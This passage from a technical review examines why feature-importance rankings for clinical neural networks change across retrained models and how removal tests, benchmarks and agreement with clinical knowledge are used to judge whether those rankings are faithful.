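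Randomness in training is harder to remove. A network starts from random weights, and gradient descent corrects some errors in them much faster than others. In the two-marker example, the loss is 19 times as sensitive to the sum of the weights as to their difference. Plain gradient descent can therefore reduce the error in the sum to a thousandth of its initial size while the error in the difference falls by only about 30%. A linear model whose weights start 1.7 apart could finish with weights near (1.6, 0.4).

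Experiments on networks fit this account. Apicella and colleagues trained sets of 100 networks on three tabular datasets of spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms. Within each set, they varied either one factor (the starting weights, the order of the training data or the dropout) or all three. They compared the top-scoring inputs of pairs of similarly accurate networks, using only cases for which both networks predicted the same class. With both plain gradients and integrated gradients, the top inputs generally overlapped least when the starting weights varied, alone or with the other two factors. Varying the starting weights also produced the fewest models close to the best accuracy, so the number of good models is a poor guide to how much their explanations differ.

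*What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which networks were trained on thirteen coral samples. Changing only the random seed made saliency select almost unrelated sets of variables. The stability index was between 0.00 and 0.06, where 0 is expected from random selection and 1 means identical sets. Hospital models trained on thousands of patients should do better, since a network can learn very little from thirteen samples, but biomarker studies with few patients and many measurements may have the same problem.

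*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings for 190 pairs of retrained models. It measured the overlap between two top-five lists as the number of shared variables divided by the number of distinct variables across both lists. The average overlap was 0.38 for a neural network, equivalent to two or three shared variables, compared with 0.80 for boosted trees and 0.76 for a random forest. The study also shows that a correlation across the whole ranking can hide disagreement about the top variables. Different kinds of model had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 because most of the 47 variables had little importance in any of them, but their top-five lists overlapped by only 0.44 on average. Chang and colleagues' five-seed check of learnable dropout was more reassuring, though it covered only one dataset and one penalty.

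The choice of patients matters most in small studies. In a least-squares regression on the two markers, the gap between the fitted weights has a variance of about 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ)), where σ² is the noise variance, n is the number of patients and ρ is the correlation. If the noise variance is 1 and the correlation is 0.9, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.63 with 50 patients and 0.14 with 1,000. A gap of at least 1.2, as in the model with weights (1.6, 0.4), would occur by chance in about one study in 17 with 50 patients and almost never with 1,000. Even with a million patients, though, the gap is rarely exactly zero, so a ranking without ties would still put either marker first half the time.

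*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) used data from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments, to measure separately how predicted risks change with the sample of training patients and with the random seed. It did not do this for importance scores. Predicted risks varied more for neural networks than for logistic regression. Increasing the training sample from 500 to 5,000 patients reduced the variation from redrawing the patients.

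### Why no single ranking can fit every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of correlated variables cannot have all of these properties:

- Faithful: the ranking puts one variable above another whenever the model's importance scores do.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of variables in order, with no ties.

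A ranking is "faithful" here if it agrees with the scores, whether or not the scores capture what the model uses. The theorem's only premise is the Rashomon property, which holds if, for any two variables in a correlated group, one model in the class scores the first variable higher and another scores the second higher.

The models with weights (1.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 1.6) illustrate the proof. A complete ranking must put one marker first, say urea nitrogen. If the ranking is stable, urea nitrogen also comes first for the mirror model. But the mirror model scores creatinine higher, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model. Starting with creatinine leads to the same contradiction.

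This argument does little more than restate its premise, and Caraker and colleagues call the proof deliberately simple. Its importance depends on whether the premise holds for real models. They show that it does if the two variables play the same role in the data and the class of models has no built-in preference between them. Under those conditions, swapping the variables in any model that scores them differently gives another model with the same error and the two scores exchanged.

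Mirror models also exist for uncorrelated variables, but they can't differ as much for the same loss of accuracy. If the two markers were independent, an extra error of 0.072 would allow weights no further apart than about 1.19 and 0.81, with permutation scores of 2.38 and 1.62. At a correlation of 0.9, the same extra error allows scores of 4.93 and 0.37. Correlation therefore makes an otherwise trivial reversal in the rankings large enough that it could change a clinical conclusion.

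The central proof, which a computer has checked in Lean, a language for formal proofs, assumes only the Rashomon property. The theorem applies to any importance score, including conditional ones. In the two-marker example, conditional permutation gives 0.61 and 0.15 and doesn't prevent the reversal.

Caraker and colleagues also calculate how unequal the scores should be, using different assumptions for each class of model. For boosted trees, which add many small decision trees in sequence, they assume a formula for how often the trees use each variable, and they assume that a variable's importance is proportional to its use. The leading variable's score should then be 1/(1 − ρ²) times the score of another variable in its group, where ρ is their correlation, or 5.3 times when ρ is 0.9. In their simulations at that correlation, the trees used the leading variable only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often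 as another in its group, depending on tree depth.

The LASSO result assumes that LASSO keeps exactly one variable from each correlated group. This is too strong, since LASSO can keep both markers in the two-marker example. The argument for neural networks gives no numerical result, and it requires training to make one variable in each group dominant. Lean verifies that the conclusions follow from assumptions like these, but not that the assumptions describe real models.

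Correlated variables can keep a stable order if their effects clearly differ. It is unclear how large the difference must be, because two of the paper's simulations with boosted trees conflict. When the correlation was 0.9 and the effects differed by 0.2, the order reversed 48% of the time in one simulation and never in the other.

### How often rankings reverse in practice

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which describe 569 tumours with 30 measurements of cell nuclei. The largest perimeter and the largest area have a correlation of 0.98, and their SHAP order reversed 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The average area and the average number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their order reversed only 2% of the time because their importance differs more.

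Of the 435 pairs of variables, 162 (37%) reversed order more than 10% of the time. But as Caraker and colleagues point out, each model had its own split into training and test patients, so this number reflects both randomness in training and the choice of patients. When all 50 models shared the same patients, 102 pairs (23%) reversed that often. The lower number is the better estimate of the effect of a new random seed.

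Neural networks were much less stable. Across 20 small networks, 380 pairs (87%) reversed order more than 10% of the time. SHAP uses random sampling to explain networks, so Caraker and colleagues also ran it 20 times on a single network. Only 11% of the pairs were unstable in that test, or 4% with a larger sample, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks. Some may also have come from different patient splits.

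The breast cancer data are unusually redundant, with about 69% of the pairs inside correlated groups. But at least 79 of the 380 unstable pairs must have been outside those groups, so correlation doesn't explain all of the instability.

On boosted trees, 91% of pairs were unstable under permutation importance, compared with 41% under SHAP. This is probably because shuffling one of 30 redundant measurements barely changes the loss, so many scores are close to zero and small random differences decide their order. A reversal between two variables that the model hardly uses has little clinical significance, but these percentages count it the same as a reversal at the top of the ranking.

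Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 boosted-tree models on each and examining pairs of variables with a correlation above 0.5. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair reversed order in more than 10% of the models. They scored every model for a given dataset on the same evaluation data, so varying test sets did not inflate this result as they did in the main breast cancer experiment. The share of datasets with such a reversal was 35% among those with fewer than 20 variables and 93% among those with more, partly because more variables give more pairs that could reverse.

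The 68% is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair, so the rest of a ranking may be reliable. With only 20 models, the survey misses about two-thirds of the pairs whose true reversal rate is exactly 10%. Six of the nine datasets that the paper describes as healthcare-related were unstable, although one of the nine is about software defects.

Hospital records have imbalanced outcomes and missing values, both of which made rankings less stable in the paper's simulations. The number of unstable correlated pairs rose from 7 of 20 with equal numbers of positive and negative outcomes to all 20 with five negatives for every positive. In a separate simulation, deleting 10% of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20. A model that predicts hospital death could face both problems, because most patients survive and most cells in an hourly grid are empty.

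### Averaging over models

Fixing the random seed makes a ranking reproducible, but the ranking is just as arbitrary. The developer gets (1.6, 0.4) on every run with the same data and software, but an update to either could still produce the mirror model, (0.4, 1.6).

Averaging importance scores over many independently trained models deals with randomness in training more directly. In the two-marker example, averaging over the two mirror models gives both markers a saliency of 1 and a permutation score of 2.65. The markers correctly tie, but their average permutation score is higher than the 2 each gets from the best model. If the developer instead averages the two models' predictions, the result is the best model, with weights (1, 1) and permutation scores of 2.

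A hospital that averages the predictions of two models is using a combined model with its own balanced ranking. If it uses only one of the two, the averaged importance scores don't describe that model. Caraker and colleagues recommend showing the single model's scores, with a warning, to people who are debugging it.

The number of models needed depends on how close the variables are. To get the order of two averages right 95% of the time, Caraker and colleagues derive a minimum of

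M = 2.71 σ² / Δ²,

where Δ is the average difference between the two variables' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For the largest perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, Δ is about 0.15σ, so the formula requires about 120.

The experiment with that pair used only 50 models. The order reversed 45% of the time with averages of 10 models, 30% with averages of 25, and never with 50. The last result is probably an artefact, because 50 models give only one possible average if each model is used once. The formula implies that an average of 50 models would still give the wrong order about 14% of the time.

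Averaging can still make the overall ranking much more consistent. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion paper, reports that averaging over deliberately varied models raised a measure of ranking stability on breast cancer data from 0.339 to 0.925. The benefit came from training the models independently, since a single model with as many trees as the whole collection had the least reproducible scores of any method tested.

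An average across models can also hide disagreement between them. Apicella and colleagues advise also reporting the standard deviation, or how often each variable ranks among the top few.

Retraining on the same patients also doesn't show how much the rankings depend on which patients are in the dataset. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) addresses this by combining the scores of all good models across resampled datasets. *Variable importance analysis with interpretable machine learning for fair risk prediction* averaged importance over a set of regression models and generally reproduced its full-data findings in subsamples of 2,500 and 500 patients.

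The main drawback is computing time, because training 25 models takes about 25 times as long as training one. Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five and adding more only for pairs that remain uncertain, which they estimate would require about 12 models on average. This is practical for regressions and small networks, but much less so for a large transformer pre-trained on millions of patients.

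### Reporting ties and groups

A developer can also leave variables unranked when their scores are too close to tell apart. For each pair of variables, Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference in scores by its standard error across models, and report a tie if the result is below 1.96. Five models are enough for a rough check, but a test with so few will miss many real differences. A tie therefore means the order is unknown, and training more models may reveal a difference.

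Passing the test is evidence for the order of two variables' average importance, but individual models can still reverse that order. Caraker and colleagues treat a pair that passes as stable, yet their formula implies that a pair that just passes with 25 models would be reversed in about 35% of individual models. Developers who want a ranking that stays the same after retraining should look at the reversal rate.

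*A novel interpretable machine learning system to generate clinical risk scores* used variable importance across many nearly optimal models to drop variables that did not contribute significantly. It selected 6 of 41 candidates for a score that predicts early death or unplanned readmission. The score performed about as well as a 16-variable model based on a conventional machine-learning ranking.

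Ranking correlated variables as a group avoids an arbitrary choice between them. The two kidney markers have a block score of 7.6 in both mirror models and in the best model, whereas their separate permutation scores add up to 5.3 in each mirror model and 4 in the best one. Block permutation needs only one trained network, so it takes far less computation than averaging.

Caraker and colleagues suggest telling readers that the variables in an unstable group are interchangeable. This is reasonable advice for choosing a prediction model's inputs, provided the developer retrains the model with them. Using it to choose a treatment would be dangerous, because perhaps only one of the variables reflects something that harms the patient.

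## Which method finds the variables a model uses: removal tests on hospital data

A ranking that stays similar after retraining can still be wrong about which variables the network uses. Researchers can check a ranking on artificial data against the formula that generated the outcome, but no such formula is known for hospital records, so there they usually test faithfulness by removal. They remove the inputs that a method ranks highest and measure how much worse the predictions become. If the method works, removing these inputs should worsen the predictions more than removing the same number at random.

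Some removal tests keep the trained network, while others train a new one on the records with variables removed. The two kinds of test can give different results for the same ranking, especially when variables are correlated.

### Removing inputs from a trained network

Keeping the network fixed is much cheaper. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, proposed measures of faithfulness for language models, and clinical studies now use two such measures:

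- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability when a researcher removes the top-ranked inputs.
- Sufficiency is the fall when the researcher removes all the other inputs and keeps only the top-ranked ones.

Suppose a network predicts that a patient has an 80% risk of death. The prediction falls to 45% when the top-ranked tenth of the inputs is removed, and to 72% when only that tenth is kept. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 35 points, and sufficiency is the second, 8 points. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

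"Removing" an input means replacing it, usually with zero or the average. If a researcher replaces most of a record, the network may receive a heart rate of 150 with average results for everything else. Its output for such a record may be erratic, and the test can't separate this effect from a real loss of information.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this problem can be. Their network classified 76.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on images damaged the same way reached 63.5%. The damaged images still contained most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

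A fixed-model test can also favour methods that resemble it. Single-feature ablation scores each input by replacing it with a baseline value and recording how much the output changes, so it has an advantage if the test removes inputs by inserting the same baseline value.

### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to separate lost information from unfamiliar inputs.

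1. Use the importance method to rank the inputs of every record in the training and test data.
2. In each record, replace the top 10% of the inputs with an uninformative value, such as the average.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training records, and measure its accuracy on the altered test records.
4. Repeat for larger shares, such as 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
5. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall under a random ranking.

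Because results vary each time a network is retrained, Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every combination of method and share of inputs removed. On three image datasets, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking.

They illustrated the need for retraining with 16 artificial variables,

x = (az + ε)/10 + dη,

where the label is whether z is positive, ε is separate noise for each variable, and η is a disturbance that all the variables share. Only four entries of a are nonzero, so only four variables contain any of the signal z. Hooker and colleagues fitted a least-squares model and tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless variables at the top. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed all 12. Without retraining, it fell quickly, which made the bad ranking look good.

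The quick fall at least partly reflects the model's real reliance on the 12 variables, though they treat it as an error of the fixed-model test. The least-squares model uses the 12 variables to estimate the disturbance η and subtract it from the other four. Replacing the 12 with a constant stops η from cancelling, so the predictions get worse. After retraining, the four informative variables can cancel η among themselves, which is why ROAR showed that a new model could do without the 12.

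### Correlated variables hide each other

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one that produced the scores, and that accuracy may not fall until every variable in a redundant group has been removed. In the two-marker example, if a network computes 2x₁, it uses urea nitrogen and ignores creatinine. Its squared error is only 0.2 above the noise. Replacing urea nitrogen with its average raises the error by 3.6, and replacing creatinine changes nothing, so a fixed-model test identifies the right marker. Under ROAR, the error is 0.19 above the noise whichever marker the researcher removes, because the retrained model can use the other one, so ROAR can't distinguish the correct ranking from the reverse.

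The result also depends on whether the researcher removes the top inputs or keeps only those. If the example also includes a lactate test x₃, with variance 1 and no correlation with the kidney markers, the outcome becomes x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + ε. The table gives the squared error above the noise after retraining.

| Top two variables | Remove them | Keep only them |
|---|---|---|
| Urea nitrogen and creatinine | 3.8 | 1 |
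| Urea nitrogen and lactate | 1.19 | 0.19 |

Removing the top variables favours the list with both kidney markers, because the model is left with no substitute, while keeping only the top variables favours the list with one kidney marker and lactate, because they carry different information. Learnable dropout tends to produce lists without redundant variables, so it would tend to score worse on ROAR, which removes the top variables, than on tests that keep them, such as the one Chang and colleagues ran on PhysioNet 2012.

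### The pattern of gaps can reveal the outcome

ROAR usually removes different inputs from different records, and the retrained network may learn from which ones are missing. Suppose a method ranks lactate first for patients who are likely to die and age first for everyone else. Removal sets lactate to exactly the population average in the first group, and the retrained network can use that value as a sign of high risk. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR scores a good ranking as poor. INVASE's selector can similarly reveal the outcome through its choice of variables.

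Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on small colour photographs. They trained a network on the removal patterns alone, with no pixel values. When the patterns came from one version of integrated gradients, this network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

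The leak also made the test inconsistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight importance methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. The correlation rose to 0.61 when they filled each gap with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the gaps harder to spot. Results with and without retraining also became similar, so Rong and colleagues recommend skipping the retraining. Their procedure, ROAD, took less than 1% of ROAR's computing time.

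This repair may not work as well on hourly records. If a patient's heart rate was 118 at 2 pm and 122 at 4 pm, filling in 120 for 3 pm removes almost no information. Dynamask has the same difficulty with steady variables. Removing the same variables from every patient is a simpler way to prevent the leak, since a pattern that never varies carries no information about the outcome. This works directly for global rankings such as keep probabilities, but the researcher must first combine local scores into one list.

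Even with no leak, a higher ROAR score doesn't prove that a ranking describes the model better. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred importance maps without using the network or the images, so the blurring couldn't add information about the network. It still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another kind of smoothing improved it in 74. ROAD had the same weakness.

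The cause is the shape of the gaps. On photographs of birds, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% after one random rectangle of the same size was removed, because scattered pixels have intact neighbours that a solid block lacks. Hospital data probably behave similarly, since 12 consecutive missing hours are harder to fill in than 12 scattered ones. A mask with a smoothness penalty could therefore do better under ROAR than an equally faithful mask with scattered cells.

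### Five networks on MIMIC-IV

Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) report the broadest ROAR test on hospital data in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*. They used 43,005 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, to predict death in hospital from 164 variables for each of the first 24 hours. About 7% of patients died.

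Five networks were trained. AutoInt used a table of summary values for each stay, such as the minimum and maximum. The other four used the hourly data: an LSTM, a convolutional network (which applies the same small filters along the whole series), a transformer, and IMV-LSTM, a recurrent network with built-in attention scores. IMV-LSTM predicted best, with an AUC of 0.955.

For each method, Meng and colleagues removed between 10% and 100% of each patient's 3,936 cells, filled the gaps with the training average, and retrained. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model catches most of the deaths with few false alarms. The table shows the average of this measure across the shares of cells removed, and a lower average means a better ranking.

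| Ranking | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer | IMV-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.615 | 0.605 | 0.662 | 0.669 |
| Permutation | 0.624 | 0.616 | 0.655 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion | 0.617 | 0.609 | 0.653 | 0.684 |
| Saliency | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.616 | 0.566 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.588 | 0.465 |
| Saliency averaged over noisy copies | 0.551 | 0.581 | 0.578 | 0.475 |
| Single-feature ablation | 0.438 | 0.479 | 0.425 | 0.408 |
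| ArchDetect | 0.369 | 0.446 | 0.379 | 0.382 |

Permutation beat a random order only on the transformer, and by a negligible margin. Gradient methods clearly beat random on three of the four networks and narrowly beat it on the convolutional network. IMV-LSTM's attention scores reached 0.533, better than random but worse than integrated gradients. ArchDetect ranked first on all four networks, followed by ablation.

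The permutation result is weak evidence about the loss-based score that most clinical studies report. Meng and colleagues instead measured the change in the network's output, as Captum does, and shuffled one cell at a time. They also filled missing hours with earlier or later values, which gave many cells exact copies next to them, so the ranking of individual cells was largely due to chance. Shuffling a variable's whole 24-hour series would have been a fairer test.

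On AutoInt, permutation did worse than a random order, scoring 0.454 against 0.401. A method that ranks inputs badly should do about as well as a random order, not much worse. Information leaking through the pattern of gaps could explain the difference, but Meng and colleagues did not test for this.

ArchDetect starts from a record of zeros, inserts one of the patient's values, divides the change in the output by that value, and squares the result. The starting record is the same for everyone, so a patient's other results don't affect the score. In a linear model, each input's score is its squared weight for every patient. ArchDetect therefore probably removes mostly the same cells from every record, which leaves the new network few patients from which to learn what those cells mean. If a method removes lactate from only half the patients, the new network can still learn from the other half.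 This difference may explain part of ArchDetect's lead, and it is an advantage under ROAR whether or not the scores describe the original network better.

The choice of baseline may have worsened the results of other methods. ArchDetect used zeros, but the default for methods that need a baseline was a random number between 0 and 1 for each input. Integrated gradients depend on the distance from the baseline, so a random baseline adds noise to every score.

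None of this explains why ablation did so much better than occlusion, which performed like a random order on all four networks. Both methods replace inputs with a baseline and record the change in the output. Their definitions differ only in that occlusion replaces a block of neighbouring cells. Settings such as the size of the block may have mattered as much as the choice of method.

Meng and colleagues also favor ArchDetect because its rankings were similar across networks, with any two of the five sharing at least 40 of their top 50 variables. They consider this agreement necessary for correctness because there is only one true set of important variables. That would hold if the scores measured information in the data, but a faithful method should rank variables differently for networks that rely on different variables.

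### The PyHealth benchmark

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent methods on MIMIC-IV and released the code in PyHealth, an open-source library for clinical models. They predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood) from diagnosis codes and laboratory results. For each task they trained a transformer, a recurrent network called StageNet, and StageNet with an added attention layer, which gives nine pairings of task and network.

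They kept the networks fixed and scored each method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency) on about 1,000 randomly chosen samples. Besides integrated gradients, they tested:

- the Chefer method, which weights a network's attention scores by their gradients and combines them across layers;
- DeepLIFT, which compares the activity of each layer with its activity for a baseline input;
- GIM, which adjusts gradients for the way attention layers compensate for changes;
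- LIME and Kernel SHAP, which query the network on many altered copies of a record.

| Method | Pairings in which it beat random scores | Pairings in which integrated gradients beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The Chefer method needs attention layers, so it was tested in only six pairings. It beat integrated gradients in four of them, which would happen by luck about a third of the time if the methods were equally good and the pairings independent. The evidence that integrated gradients beat random scores is much stronger, since nine wins out of nine would happen by luck about once in 512 times. Counting wins ignores the margins, but Fan and colleagues report that integrated gradients were close behind where they did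 not come first.

DeepLIFT and LIME each did worse than random scores in three pairings. For DeepLIFT, all three involved networks with attention. A published explanation that did worse than random scores would be worthless, and readers would have no way of noticing, because the list of variables could still look sensible.

The methods differ more clearly in speed. Explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality dataset would take an estimated 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated gradients were 36% faster than LIME, and the Chefer method was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, so it would take roughly three hours. Fan and colleagues suggest adding attention to a network to make it easier to explain, and doing so with StageNet hardly changed its accuracy on most measures.

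Some of the networks were poor predictors. The transformer predicted length of stay correctly 24% of the time, compared with 59% for StageNet, and the Chefer method did badly only when applied to the transformer on this task. For ketoacidosis, the area under the precision-recall curve was at most 0.11. Even if a ranking correctly shows which variables a weak network uses, it provides little information about the disease.

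The benchmark supports integrated gradients over the other methods it tested, but it doesn't show how gradient methods compare with permutation importance or learned masks, because it included neither.

### Fourteen methods and two patients

*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) covers all three families. It applies 14 methods, including permutation, ablation, integrated gradients, Dynamask and ExtremalMask, to a network trained on HiRID. Every five minutes, the network predicts whether circulatory failure will begin within 12 hours. Its inputs are 231 variables at up to 2,016 time points, or up to 465,696 cells per stay, so altering one cell at a time is impractical.

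Yadav and Subbian chose two patients with a full week of data and more than one period of circulatory failure, and compared the methods' importance maps by eye. Gradient maps for two predictions five minutes apart looked very different and gave most of the importance to the current time point. Permutation and ablation maps looked like random noise. Yadav and Subbian concluded that learned masks are more reliable because masks can reward continuity over time.

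They did not remove any inputs to check whether the network used the cells that the masks highlighted. Their main objection to gradients is that a patient's condition rarely changes in five minutes. That is true, but the network may still respond strongly to its newest measurement, and a faithful map would show that.

The methods also explain different things. A gradient map explains the prediction at one time point, so a full stay has 2,016 of them. Dynamask and ExtremalMask each produced one map for the whole stay, which will naturally look steadier.

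Yadav and Subbian observed that maps from ablation, occlusion and permutation often gave importance to measurements taken after the prediction. Because they had built the network so that later data can't affect earlier predictions, changing a later value should leave the prediction exactly as it was. A nonzero score for such a value suggests a fault in how the software calculated or combined the scores.

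### Comparisons that use other evidence

Hospital alert records can provide a partial check on feature rankings. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, predicted whether a patient on an Australian hospital ward would set off an emergency alert within eight hours. The hospital's system recorded which measurement triggered each alert, such as blood pressure or oxygen saturation. For correct predictions, the researchers checked whether the top-ranked variable matched the trigger.

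This test is useful to a doctor who wants to know what is about to go wrong, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. A network may correctly predict a fall in blood pressure from a rising heart rate, and a faithful method would then rank heart rate first and fail the test.

Brankovic and colleagues also measured how often the methods agreed. They applied SHAP to boosted trees and to a neural network. They also applied Deep Taylor Decomposition to the neural network, which passes a prediction back through the network's layers and divides it among the inputs. All the methods chose the same top variable for 82% to 84% of patients, depending on how strictly the researchers matched variables, but the same top two for only 20% and the same top three for less than 3%. On a second dataset, of children's hospital readmissions, agreement fell from 55% on the top variable to less than 1% on the top two.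 Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, because the trees and the network are different models. *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (2024), the journal version, describes the methods in its subtitle as "Untrustworthy but could be useful".

*Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP, LIME and a rule-based method on four public healthcare tables. All three methods explained the same random forest, so differences between models did not affect the comparison. SHAP had perfect "fidelity", while LIME's explanations were simpler, less accurate and more variable between patients.

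Fidelity here means that a patient's scores add up to the model's output. The version of SHAP for decision trees guarantees this by design, so a perfect result confirms only that the scores add up, not that the method divides the total correctly among the variables. The same limit applies to the completeness of integrated gradients.

BenchXAI, by Metsch and Hauschild, is another benchmark with public code and several tasks. According to Fan and colleagues, it does not compare methods across combinations of models and tasks, and it leaves out newer attention-based methods.

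Methods can disagree sharply even within one study. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, found that SHAP ranked high blood pressure first of 12 variables and permutation ranked it last. They attribute this to correlated variables that fill in for blood pressure when its values are shuffled. The paper gives conflicting figures for the overall agreement between methods, so this example is more useful than the averages.

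### Why the winners differ

Many of the winning methods were never tested against each other. ArchDetect and ablation performed best on MIMIC-IV in one study and the Chefer method performed best in another, but neither study compared the Chefer method with either of the other two.

| Study | Evidence | Permutation | Gradients | Learned masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Removal with retraining | Yes, cell by cell | Yes | No |
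| Fan and colleagues | Removal, fixed networks | No | Yes | No |
| Yadav and Subbian | Visual comparison | Yes, cell by cell | Yes | Yes |
| Brankovic and colleagues | Recorded alert triggers | No | Deep Taylor only | No |

The two removal studies sometimes conflict where they overlap. DeepLIFT did worse than random in three of Fan and colleagues' pairings, all of which involved attention, but it beat random on Meng and colleagues' transformer (0.594 against 0.662 for random). A sampling version of the Shapley value did no better than random in Meng and colleagues' test, while Kernel SHAP beat random in all nine of Fan and colleagues' pairings.

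Retraining is one likely reason, because it lets a new network use substitutes for the removed inputs. The studies also used different baselines and inputs. Meng and colleagues scored thousands of hourly cells, many of which were copies of neighbouring cells. Integrated gradients did better than random in both studies, so that result is less likely to depend on the details of either test.

Learned masks have done well in removal tests, but mostly in their own developers' papers, such as the ContraLSP comparison on MIMIC-III. An independent comparison would need to apply loss-based permutation of whole variables, integrated gradients with a stated baseline, and learned masks to the same network. Removing the same variables or blocks of hours from every patient would prevent the pattern of removals from leaking information. Testing the network without retraining would show which variables it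 uses, and retraining it after each removal would show which of those the remaining data could replace.

Until someone runs that comparison, a developer can test a few methods on the hospital's own neural network. The two essential baselines are a random ordering of the features and single-feature ablation. Some published methods have done worse than random ordering, and only ArchDetect beat single-feature ablation in Meng and colleagues' results.

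## Checking rankings against clinical knowledge

Few clinical papers run removal tests. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a review of 213 cardiac studies, almost half of which did not evaluate their explanations at all. Most of the others compared them with the medical literature, and 11% asked healthcare professionals for feedback. Both approaches test whether a ranking is plausible to clinicians, but its plausibility does not determine whether it is faithful to the network.

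### The usual argument

Papers often treat a plausible ranking as evidence for the whole system. In *Development and validation of ‘Patient Optimizer’ (POP) algorithms for predicting surgical risk*, alignment with clinical practice "provides confidence that learning is effective and generalisable". *An Optimized Machine Learning Model Accurately Predicts In-Hospital Outcomes at Admission* uses importance scores that match clinical knowledge to "build trust" and help deployment. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

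1. Medicine already knows the main risk factors for the outcome.
2. The ranking puts those factors near the top.
3. A method that misdescribed the model would not have done this, so the method is right.
4. A model that relies on known risk factors is sound.

The first premise is often true, but known risk factors describe patients, and a network may predict well without using all of them. In intensive care, nearly every measurement has some known link to death, so a reader can find clinical support for almost any ranking.

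A high ranking for known clinical factors means little if they were bound to rank high. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 169 studies of AI for chronic kidney disease in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*. In 122 of them, the models recognised disease that was already present, often from creatinine and related tests. Because creatinine helps define the disease, it will almost inevitably rank first in a model that uses it this way.

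The third premise is the weakest. Ranking variables by their correlation with the outcome would produce a sensible-looking list without ever running the network. For the network that computes 2x₁ and ignores creatinine, this ranking puts the two markers level. A doctor would approve because both measure kidney function, but the ranking is wrong about the network. Doctors would find the opposite error equally plausible, since correlated markers can swap places whenever the model is retrained.

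A plausible ranking is stronger evidence that a method is faithful when unfaithful methods rarely produce one. Suppose a developer gives a method a 50% chance of being faithful, and that 90% of faithful rankings and 70% of unfaithful ones look plausible. Seeing a plausible ranking should then raise the developer's confidence to only 56%. If just 10% of unfaithful rankings looked plausible, it should rise to 90%.

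The fourth premise fails when a model uses a known risk factor in the wrong direction or for the wrong reason. A faithful ranking for a flawed model should often look wrong, and revealing such flaws is the main reason to compute one.

| | Faithful method | Unfaithful method |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | Usually looks plausible | Looks plausible if the scores follow known associations |
| Flawed model | Often looks wrong, which exposes the flaw | Can look plausible, which hides the flaw |

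### Overlap with a severity score

*MIMIC-IF* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the removal study on MIMIC-IV, compared the rankings from its best method, ArchDetect, with SAPS-II. This score estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital from measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure, urea nitrogen and level of consciousness. Fourteen of the networks' inputs were SAPS-II measurements, and ArchDetect ranked this group as important in all five networks. Meng and colleagues took this as "indicating the correctness of results".

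The score's developers chose its variables because they predict hospital death, which the networks were also predicting. Any ranking that roughly follows predictive value should therefore place many of these variables high, whether or not it describes the network.

Insurance type and marital status also ranked high, although SAPS-II contains neither. Meng and colleagues read this as a sign that the networks might be unfair. They may be right, and insurance could also be a proxy for age, since Medicare patients are often elderly. But if agreement with SAPS-II supports the method, this disagreement should count against it. If we attribute disagreement to the model instead, no result could count against the method.

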